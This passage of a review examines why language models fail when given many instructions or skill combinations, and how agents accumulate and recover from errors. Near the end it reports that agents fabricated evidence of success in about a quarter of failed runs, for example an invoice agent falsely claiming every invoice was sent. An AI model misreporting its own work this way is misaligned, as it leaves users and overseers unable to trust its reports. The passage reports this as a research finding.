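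Small programs check each instruction, which matters because language models grade leniently. GPT-4o passed 66% of responses to prompts with ten writing instructions, but only 21% passed the programs' checks for all ten.

The researchers fitted each forecasting method to about half of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The two halves shared no writing tasks, programming problems, combinations of five writing instructions or combinations of three coding instructions. Prompts with six coding instructions all used the same six, so only their programming problems were new in the test half.

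The table gives the average error over six models, in percentage points:

| Forecast | 5 writing | 10 writing | 3 coding | 6 coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of isolated accuracies | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Product of in-context accuracies | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Beta-binomial model | 5 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Logistic regression on the number of instructions | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| The same, plus which instructions they are | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

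Both products assume independence and differ only in where their accuracies come from, so most of the product rule's error comes from transfer. For example, GPT-4o followed 94% of writing instructions given alone and 85% of those given in sets of ten. The tenth powers of these averages are 54% and 20%, and GPT-4o followed all ten instructions on 21% of prompts. By this rough calculation, transfer accounts for a 34-point overestimate and dependence for a one-point underestimate. Dependence could have had a much larger effect, because ten components at 85% accuracy can have a joint accuracy anywhere from 0% to 85%.

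Accuracy on single instructions also poorly predicted which model would do best when given many. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 72B both followed 95% of instructions given alone. When given ten at once, Claude followed 93% of them and Qwen followed 75%. The gap was wider in the share of prompts where the model followed all ten, which was 48% for Claude and 2% for Qwen.

The product of in-context accuracies is not much use as a forecast, because measuring those accuracies requires running prompts with the same number of instructions. Anyone who has run the exact combination can count how often the model followed every instruction. The test does show, however, that accuracies measured in some combinations can carry over to others of the same size.

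### When one instruction spoils another

One coding instruction limits every line to 79 characters. When it was the only instruction in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. When the prompt also contained the other five instructions, Gemini followed it 20% of the time and Claude 2%. Claude's average accuracy on single coding instructions was 96%, which gives a forecast of 78% for all six, but it followed all six on only 1% of prompts.

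Claude's results on smaller sets suggest that the line limit clashed with one other instruction in particular. If the line limit always failed alongside that instruction, and all combinations were equally common, 93% of pairs, 80% of triples, 60% of sets of four and 33% of sets of five would avoid the clash. Claude followed every instruction in 84%, 67%, 48% and 29% of all sets of those sizes. These rates are slightly lower, as they would be if Claude also made occasional errors on the other instructions.

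The other instruction in the pair may have been the one to include the MIT licence, a standard legal notice. In its usual layout, one line has 78 characters, and the "# " that marks a Python comment brings it to 80. If so, testing the 15 possible pairs would have revealed the problem.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, propose testing pairs of instructions for this reason. They look for "soft conflicts", instructions that are hard but not impossible to follow together, such as writing 300 words without repeating any. For each set of instructions, they had a model attempt every pair and scored how often it failed at least one of the two. Models did worse on sets with higher conflict scores, but the correlation weakened from −0.79 for sets of two instructions to −0.37 for sets of ten, so pair scores predicted performance less well as the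 sets grew.

Elder and colleagues also argue that conflict helps explain why accuracy falls as instructions are added, because the average conflict score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten. But the score is the total of failures on all pairs divided by the number of instructions, so it rises as instructions are added even if the failure rate per pair stays the same, and that rate stayed at about 0.23. A single difficult instruction also counts as conflicting with every instruction it is paired with.

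Accuracy can fall as instructions are added, even when they don't conflict. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text, where no rule interferes with another. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, and a smaller share with more. When every word needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19 rules at that accuracy.

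### Forecasting from the number of instructions

Harada and colleagues' logistic regression uses no component accuracies at all. It assumes that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bn

where P is the probability of following all n instructions, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's past results. If b is negative, each extra instruction reduces the odds of success, P/(1 − P), by the same proportion. Fitting the formula requires passes and failures on prompts of several sizes. About 50 tasks at each size gave stable estimates, or 500 writing prompts and 300 coding prompts in total.

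With results from every size available, the regression missed by only 2 points at ten writing instructions, but that error is for average accuracy across the test prompts. The formula gives every set of ten the same forecast, so it cannot identify which sets contain a pair of instructions that work badly together. Adding the identity of each instruction improved the predicted averages slightly, but the regression still gave each instruction the same effect regardless of the others in the set.

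Forecasts were much less reliable for prompts with more instructions than any used to fit the regression. When the researchers fitted it only to prompts with five or fewer writing instructions, its average error at ten instructions rose to 15 points, with a standard deviation of 16 across models. Including prompts with up to seven instructions reduced the error to 9 points, and including those with up to nine reduced it to 3. For coding, a regression fitted to prompts with three or fewer instructions was off by 14 points at six.

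Such a forecast can be wrong. GPT-4o followed all the writing instructions on 94% of prompts with one instruction and 57% of prompts with five. Fitting the formula to those two results predicts 6% for prompts with ten, but the measured figure was 21%.

### Reasoning and newer models

Written reasoning helped on the writing tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, followed all ten instructions on 38% of prompts, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 78% at its highest effort setting. With six coding instructions, however, o3-mini scored 37%, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

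*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models with up to five coding instructions, with reasoning turned on where a model supported it. Claude 4 Opus scored best on practical programming tasks. It followed a single instruction on 89% of tasks and all five on 47%, while raising its single-instruction accuracy to the fifth power predicts 55%. For the seven leading models, the same calculation is 3 to 14 points too high on practical tasks but 2 to 6 points too low on programming-contest problems.

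The added instructions also made the code less likely to work. With five instructions, the share of solutions that passed their functional tests fell by an average of about 6% relative to the share with none. For a user who needs code that is both correct and well styled, correctness is therefore another component whose accuracy changes when instructions are added.

The product of single-instruction accuracies was also too low a prediction in *ComplexIF* (2026). All 14 models exceeded it, by 3.0 points on average with two instructions and 6.0 points with three. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce this result.

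Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 instructions drawn from 36 types. GPT-5.5 followed 98% of instructions given alone, 80% in sets of eight and 53% in sets of twelve, so transfer fails in newer models too. Averaged over all models, accuracy per instruction in a set of k was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

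Vasileva fitted this curve to sets of up to eight instructions, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 points. The error is this small partly because errors for individual models cancel out. At twelve instructions, curves fitted to each model separately were too low for 10 of the 15 models and too high for others.

Vasileva concludes that failures within a response are nearly independent, since their pairwise correlation averages only 0.067. The results for whole prompts suggest more dependence. Claude 4.7 Opus followed 80% of the instructions in sets of five. If failures were independent, it would have followed all five on about 33% of prompts (0.8^5), but it did so on at least half. One reason may be that responses that run out of space can fail every instruction at once. Raising Claude's output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place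 to second.

In tests on three models, allowing five attempts per prompt raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 points. Independent attempts would have raised it by more than 50, but the models tended to repeat the same failure.

### Hundreds of instructions

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Less than a year later, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that newer models included all 500, and that GPT-5.5 included about 99% of a list of 5,000.

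GPT-5.5 followed only 53% of Vasileva's instructions in sets of twelve. Including a given word is much easier than, for example, making each sentence longer than the last, so the number of instructions is a poor measure of difficulty unless the instructions are similar.

A model can follow each instruction with high accuracy and still produce almost no perfect responses. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules of mixed types. By 80 rules, the share of perfect responses had fallen to zero for every model, regardless of how the prompt presented the rules.

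Both the rate and the kind of failure have changed. At high densities, the 2025 models mostly left words out, which a reader could easily miss. In the later test, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a message that the request was impractical, Claude Opus 4.7 refused some prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report.

### Compatible, simple and checkable instructions

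Harada and colleagues' results apply to compatible instructions that a short program can check. Their writing benchmark does not check whether the response does the underlying task, so a blog post could follow all ten instructions and still be useless. A response can also pass a program's check without doing what the instruction intended. When Vasileva's prompts asked for blocks of code, 82% of the responses that passed the check for code blocks contained empty ones.

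Instructions for real agents are longer and more varied. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, some of which apply only under certain conditions. According to Kutomanov's review, even the best model in that study fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Nesting also makes requirements harder to follow. In *IFHierBench* (2026), which arranges requirements in a tree, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had more than trivial accuracy at three levels deep.

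An invoice agent may have to request a purchase order if the customer is new, unless a manager has already approved the sale. Harada and colleagues left conditional and multi-step instructions like this to future work, so their small forecasting errors are no evidence that the same regression would work for such instructions.

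## Tests that combine randomly chosen skills

Other tests draw combinations of skills at random from a long list, so that a model is unlikely to have practised any particular combination. The best-known test of this kind, *Skill-Mix*, came from a theory about how many skills a language model can combine as it gets larger.

### A theory of skills and scale

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) start from the idea that understanding even a short text takes several skills at once. In their example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader must resolve a pronoun, understand the word "because" and know something about demonstrations.

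"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" describes a network with skills on one side and texts on the other, where each text is linked to k randomly chosen skills. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts linked to that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about texts linked to both.

The argument begins with a model's loss, part of which reflects the unpredictability of language that no model can remove. The rest, called excess loss, comes from the model's own mistakes. In a published scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, excess loss falls by about half when the model and its training data both grow tenfold.

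They then assume that excess loss shows up as wrong answers to questions about the texts. If the average loss on these questions is δ per text, and a text fails when its loss is at least 1/2, then at most a fraction 2δ of the texts can fail, because a larger fraction would push the average above δ.

Those failures could all fall on texts that need the same few skills, but because texts are linked to skills at random, the failures can't include a large share of the texts for many skills. The theorem therefore guarantees, for example, that at least 80% of skills have at most 16% of their texts in the failed set.

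To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two at a time. A joined text fails if either half fails, so the failure rate at most doubles. Each joined text uses 2k random skills, which they treat as k random pairs. The theorem then applies to pairs as it did to single skills, except that the failure rate may be twice as high. Halving the excess loss cancels that doubling, so a tenfold scale-up brings pairs to the level the theorem guaranteed for single skills before the scale-up. A hundredfold scale-up does the same for sets of four skills, and a thousandfold for sets of eight.

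Halving a small error rate has a similar effect under the product rule, which multiplies success rates and so assumes that a model's errors are independent. Arora and Goyal add failure rates instead, so they do not have to assume independence.

Their other assumptions are strong. Each text needs exactly k skills, which are drawn independently. Some skills may be more common than others, but no two can tend to appear together or apart, as metaphor and rhyme do in real writing. Performance on the questions must closely track excess loss, which nobody can calculate from text alone because that requires knowing how unpredictable the text is to people. Arora and Goyal also acknowledge that the theory does not predict how quickly loss falls on particular kinds of text, such as mathematics, and that many combinations may remain unlearned.

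The theory is difficult to use for forecasting mainly because it contains no isolated accuracies. Its measure of competence on a "single" skill is an in-context accuracy, since the texts used also require k − 1 other skills. The theory also assumes much of what one might want it to explain, because most new texts contain new combinations of skills and the scaling law already states that models keep improving on new texts.

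### Writing with random skills

*Skill-Mix* tests writing instead of comprehension. It uses 101 skills that have Wikipedia entries or listings, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. The tester draws k skills and one topic at random and asks the model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, using all k skills. The model may revise its first answer.

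A second language model grades the text. It gives one point for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit, for a maximum of k + 3 points. The first model writes three texts for each combination of skills, and only the best one counts. The grader marks each text three times, and a majority vote decides each point. The researchers took the test themselves with four skills and needed more than seven minutes per text.

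These results from 2023 show the percentage of combinations with full marks:

| Writer and grading | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, graded by GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| The same, with stricter rules | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-4, graded by LLaMA 2 70B | 90 | 87 | 57 | 63 | 27 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, graded by GPT-4 | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
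| LLaMA 2 70B, graded by itself | 90 | 47 | 40 | 13 | – |

The stricter rules give no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name, and they leave out the 17 skills most common in web text. When GPT-4 did the grading, it scored far higher than the other models. GPT-3.5 got full marks on 20% of combinations of three skills, even under the looser rules.

GPT-4's failed texts usually came close to full marks. With four skills, its best texts showed 88% of the requested skills on average and earned full marks 52% of the time, which works out to one missing skill per failed text. With five skills, failed texts lacked 1.1 skills on average. A reader could easily overlook one missing rhetorical device in a fluent paragraph.

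### Had the model seen the combinations before?

Arora and Goyal use a counting argument to show that a model that can handle most combinations of eight skills cannot have learned each one from an example. With 10,000 skills there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such combinations, far more than a training set of 10 trillion tokens could cover.

The numbers in *Skill-Mix* are much smaller. The 84 less common skills form 30.9 million sets of five, or 3.1 billion tasks when combined with 100 topics. The researchers used RedPajama, a public collection of training text with up to 50 billion sentences, so there are enough sentences to cover every task. The argument therefore also depends on how rare the skills and topics are. In the researchers' estimate, an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If they occur independently, the expected number of examples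 of a given task with five skills is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7% of these tasks appear in the collection. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of them under the stricter rules, so at least 5 of those 12 percentage points must come from new combinations. With six skills, the expected number is 0.001, so nearly all of the 8% of tasks on which GPT-4 earned full marks must use new combinations. With four skills it is 4.7, so this argument can't show that any of the successes came from new combinations.

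The result for five skills is fragile. The strict scores appear to reuse the original 100 combinations, of which only about 39 would contain no common skill, so 12% is about five successes. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, estimates that 11% of the tasks would appear in a training set of 2 trillion tokens, and notes that GPT-4's training set may have been larger. The result for six skills rests on two or three successes but has a much wider margin. Both results assume that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. The assumption may fail for larger groups, since a political speech, for example, may use many rhetorical devices at once.

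Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the model did not copy a text with the same skills and topic. The length limit forces at least two of the five skills to share a sentence, but the other three can each have their own. A model could therefore produce a new combination of five skills by putting familiar pairs and single skills in separate sentences, which is easier than integrating all five.

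### Learning to combine from examples

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* tested whether training could teach small models to combine skills. GPT-4 wrote the 13,957 training texts, which all earned full marks and each showed one, two or three skills. The texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills. The "held-out" skills, from categories such as reasoning, logic and common sense, appeared only on their own.

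After fine-tuning on these texts, Mistral 7B's success rate on held-out skills rose from 8% to 49% with three skills, from 1% to 26% with four, and from 1% to 13% with five. LLaMA 2 13B improved from 4% to 37% with three skills, but reached only 9% with four and 2% with five. The training texts never combined more than three skills, so the models had learned something more general than particular combinations of skills.

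Training on single skills helped much less. It raised LLaMA's accuracy on single literary and rhetorical skills from 52% to 87%, but its accuracy on pairs fell from 17% to 15%. The same training raised Mistral's accuracy on pairs from 18% to 43%. Texts with three skills were especially useful. LLaMA reached 11% accuracy with four skills after training on a mixed set of 8,000 texts that included some three-skill texts, compared with 1% after training on about 10,000 texts with only one or two skills.

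Some of the improvement may come from learning GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results. The researchers repeated part of the grading with Claude 3 Opus and found the same pattern. They lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points.

Later researchers have also used the test to study training in small models. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that models trained on single skills fail on combinations partly because they stop reasoning after using one skill. They placed strings of random letters before some of the worked solutions in the training data, which taught the model to begin a solution after other text. At test time, they prompted it to continue until it had written one solution per skill.

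This method raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 4% to 96% on a task that required finding the next letter of the alphabet and then multiplying its character code. The share of answers that used both skills rose from 0% to 99%. Gains were much smaller on other tasks, such as an increase from 42% to 49% on *Skill-Mix* pairs of one literary and one rhetorical skill. The method also requires knowing in advance how many skills a task needs.

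### Can reinforcement learning teach composition?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that earn a reward, usually for a correct final answer, more likely. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill practised separately. The model's accuracy often exceeded 69% on the separate skills, but its accuracy on problems that needed both usually rose by only a few points, if at all.

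This is less surprising because some component skills were still weak after training, and because the researchers deliberately chose problems that cannot be solved by using one skill after the other. The model solved only 22% of one kind of pattern-matching problem, for example. In one of the combined tests, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. It is then asked for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that listed the real roots of each polynomial would find 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, with none in common. The problem needs an idea that neither practised skill supplies, so the completeness premise fails.

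Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using tasks that do break into steps. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as by removing the vowels, and gave the functions meaningless names like func_16. The model then had to work out the result of applying several of these functions in turn.

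After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model's accuracy on them was about 90%. The product rule therefore predicts 81% for pairs and 73% for triples, but the model scored below 25% on pairs and near zero on triples. After reinforcement learning on pairs instead, it scored 64% on new pairs, about 30% on triples and 15% on sets of four. These last three tests used functions that the model had never seen combined. When it was trained to imitate its own correct answers to the same training pairs, it scored only 15% on new pairs and under 3% on triples.

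Training on pairs also changed the type of error. On problems with three functions, the model trained on single functions usually failed by ignoring all but one function or misreading how they fitted together. After training on pairs, its most common failure was a mistake within a single function. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the simplest version of the puzzle.

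The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, training on separate skills did little to improve performance on problems that combined them. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor result in *OMEGA* to the absence of combined problems in training. This is plausible, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether training on combined problems would have been enough for those that need a new idea.

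Several later studies support training on combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 46% to 74% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on those skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks.

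The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only strengthen it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts only if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started training on two-part problems, which their model could already solve occasionally. A model that starts with longer problems and never solves one gets no reward to learn from.

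Task design explains much of the disagreement over separate skills, but it does not yet explain the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning adds new ability to combine them. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning added no ability to handle longer combinations in a program-writing task. Models learned composition from a few worked examples that allowed no shortcuts, but learned nothing from ten times as many that allowed them. In contrast, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which used an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model rarely solved even in a very large number of attempts.

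### How accuracy falls as skills are added

The follow-up study measured single skills as well as combinations, so it allows a direct test of the product rule. The table shows the percentage of full marks for the fine-tuned Mistral model on held-out skills:

| | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 97 | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |
| Powers of 97% | 97 | 94 | 91 | 89 | 86 |
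| Powers adjusted for three attempts | 97 | 86 | 70 | 54 | 40 |

The last row accounts for the rule that only the best of three texts counts. If attempts are independent, a 97% chance of at least one success in three means a 69% chance per attempt. For two skills, the chance per attempt is then 0.69², or 48%, and the chance of at least one success in three is 86%. Real attempts probably tend to fail together, so the proper forecast would lie between the two rows. The forecasts in both rows are far too high for three or more skills.

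Two groups of skills can also have the same single-skill accuracy but very different accuracy when combined. After training on single skills only, LLaMA scored 87% on both literary and rhetorical skills and the held-out skills. On pairs, it scored 15% for literary and rhetorical skills and 43% for the held-out skills. The order and grouping of steps can matter too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learning Countdown mastered lopsided solutions later than those that split the work evenly, and that some lopsided forms remained unreliable at the same depth.

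Extrapolating from smaller combinations works better but is still unreliable. Under the looser rules, each extra skill reduced GPT-4's score by about a quarter, from 94% with two skills to 29% with six. Under the stricter rules, extrapolating from its scores for two to four skills gives about 34% for five, but it scored 12%. On ordinary mathematics problems, accuracy can decline more slowly. Yin and colleagues sorted problems from the MATH collection by the number of skills they require, and their model's accuracy fell from 59% with two skills to 47% with three, 37% with four and 23% with five. Problems that require more skills may also be harder in other ways.

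The grader can affect the curve as much as the model does. If a model always shows every skill but the grader independently misses each one 5% of the time, the model will appear to succeed on 90% of pairs and 77% of sets of five. Real graders differ by much more than this. When the fine-tuned LLaMA model was tested on three skills drawn from the whole list, Claude 3 Opus gave full marks on 57% of combinations and GPT-4 on 33%. LLaMA 2 70B gave especially high grades to models from its own family. With three or more skills, it ranked the smallest LLaMA well above Mistral 7B, while GPT-4 put Mistral slightly ahead on most measures. Five researchers also graded a small sample, and their grades differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's.

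A forecaster can use a test like *Skill-Mix* to estimate a model's average success on new combinations of skills drawn from the same list, if the number of skills per combination and the grader stay the same. If the list, the number of skills or the grader changes, the forecaster needs a new measurement.

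## Error rates and recovery over long chains of steps

Each token that a language model writes depends on the ones before it. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" that errors must therefore build up. If every token has the same chance e of making the answer wrong, and a wrong answer can never become right again, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

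(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per token, e, is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

This is the product rule applied to tokens. It assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same premises but concludes that a small cut in the error rate greatly lengthens the chain a model can complete, so the formula is discouraging only if error rates stop falling.

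The premises are also doubtful. Most answers can be worded in many ways, so many token choices do no harm, and a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" can still reach a correct answer. But dropping the premises could also lower the predicted accuracy, because the error rate could rise along the chain.

### Long chains with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gave the model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without written reasoning.

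The test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would stay above 50% for 68 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the chain got longer. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried over from earlier turns cannot explain the decline.

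To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the artificial answers were all correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the text, and any further decline as the researchers added errors, from the errors.

Length and earlier errors both lowered accuracy. The effect of length shrank in larger models, and very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. The effect of earlier errors, called *self-conditioning* in the paper, did not shrink with size. Self-conditioning may occur because models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a series of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

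Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove this effect. However, Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of the training, or because these models do not see their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the earlier turns also helped ordinary models, but asking them to check their answers did not fully remove the effect.

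Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up at most six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, long outputs can be correct even if LeCun's formula holds.

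A newer model, GPT-5.2, shows signs of the reverse effect, in which correct steps lead to more correct steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) had it predict eight consecutive moves in a puzzle, with the solution method given in the prompt. When the first move was right, the later ones stayed highly accurate. However, the result pools many starting positions, and the first move may be right mainly where all eight moves are easy.

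### Ending correctly and never going wrong

A simple model shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose an agent's work is always in either a correct or a wrong state. In each step, correct work has a 2% chance of going wrong and wrong work has a 50% chance of returning to a correct state. If Pₜ is the probability that the work is correct after t steps, then

Pₜ₊₁ = 0.98 × Pₜ + 0.5 × (1 − Pₜ)

Suppose a run that is on track has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, and a run that has gone wrong has a 50% chance of recovering. The probability that a run is on track starts at 1 and soon settles at 0.5/(0.02 + 0.5), or 96%, where as many runs go wrong as recover at each step. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%.

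The 96% figure applies when only the final state matters and the agent can undo every error, such as when it drafts a report that nobody reads until it is finished. The 13% figure applies when a single error ruins the task, such as when the agent pays 100 suppliers and can't reverse any payment.

Most jobs lie between these extremes. The next table assumes that some errors are permanent and that the agent still has a 50% chance per step of fixing any other error:

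| Share of errors that are permanent | Chance that the work is correct after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 45% | 40% |
| 100% | 13% |

A forecaster needs to know both how often errors occur and how many of them are permanent. Analysts of human error similarly account for the chance that an operator or a colleague will catch a mistake in time.

### How often agents recover

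Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using desktop software and websites. The agents fixed 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks, usually within two or three steps. The rate also depends on the model. On the same desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 44% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64%.

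These results do not fit a constant chance of recovery at each step. If that chance were 50%, only 0.1% of errors would remain after ten steps, but 45% of the desktop errors remained when the run ended. Although some of these probably occurred too late to fix, the data look more like a mixture of errors that agents fix quickly and errors that they never fix, as in the table above.

Fixing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed some, and 21% of those in which they fixed none.

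Two other studies measured how often runs succeeded despite an error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs in programming, terminal use and science. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they made a clear first mistake. This figure excludes the roughly 43% of failed runs in which trouble built up without one clear mistake.

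*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from seven models on programming tasks in a terminal. Agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs. That percentage leaves out the 1,184 failed runs, so it doesn't show how often runs with errors succeeded. If every failed run contained an error, agents succeeded in about 27% of the runs in which they made one, which is close to Rahman and colleagues' figure.

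The errors that cause runs to fail tend to come early. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error typically came at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed that it had worked, built a website in the wrong place and saw the first error message 21 steps later. The median gap between the decisive error and the point where recovery was no longer possible was one step, although the researchers could identify that point only in hindsight.

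Agents often miss evidence of mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents never noticed the first mistake in 38.5% of runs, and they caught it only about one time in seven when there was no error message or other visible sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 95 failed runs by teams of agents, annotated by an AI model. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. When they did respond to a problem, they never fully removed the error.

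Agents can notice their mistakes and still fail to fix them. Rahman and colleagues found that agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Programming agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the error and passing tests confirmed the repair. The paper calls these recovery results "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than its other findings.

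In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models recover from errors. They took failed runs on long office tasks, restored the computer to its state up to 25 steps after the decisive error, and had the same model continue. GPT 5.5 completed the task in 21.7% of these trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. Across six models, agents noticed the error unprompted in 20% to 38% of trials. It helped somewhat to tell them that an error existed, and much more to tell them where it was. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, and none recovered from an error made 25 steps earlier.

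These rates are lower than those of Duan and colleagues partly because Hu and colleagues used only runs that had failed, which excluded errors the agents had already fixed. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start, so its few failures were probably unusually hard to repair.

Skill at a task and skill at recovery can also improve separately. Further training on successful runs raised a Qwen model's success rate from a clean start from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery raised the recovery rate by ten percentage points. The small model in *ReflectPO* (2026) later corrected 19% of its wrong steps and fixed every error in only 14% of the runs that contained errors.

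Users may not be able to tell that a run has failed. In 84% of Rahman and colleagues' failed programming and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and the fabrication usually began at or after the point of no return. An invoice agent that has passed that point may therefore falsely report that it sent every invoice.

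### Whether errors cause more errors

Rahman and colleagues found that programming agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Differences between runs could produce this pattern even if one error does not cause the next.

Suppose 10% of runs are on tasks the agent barely understands, and it gets 45% of the steps wrong in those runs and 0.3% wrong in the rest. Within each run the steps are independent, so no error causes another. Across all runs, a step is wrong 2.9% of the time after a correct step and 42% of the time after a wrong one, because a wrong step makes it likely that the run is on a task the agent barely understands.

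Comparing repeated attempts by the same model at the same task removes much of this problem. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied cases in which a model succeeded on some of its three attempts and failed on others. Lee called a tool "off-path" if it did not appear in most successful runs by other families of models. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path, after allowing for each run's overall tendency to use such tools.

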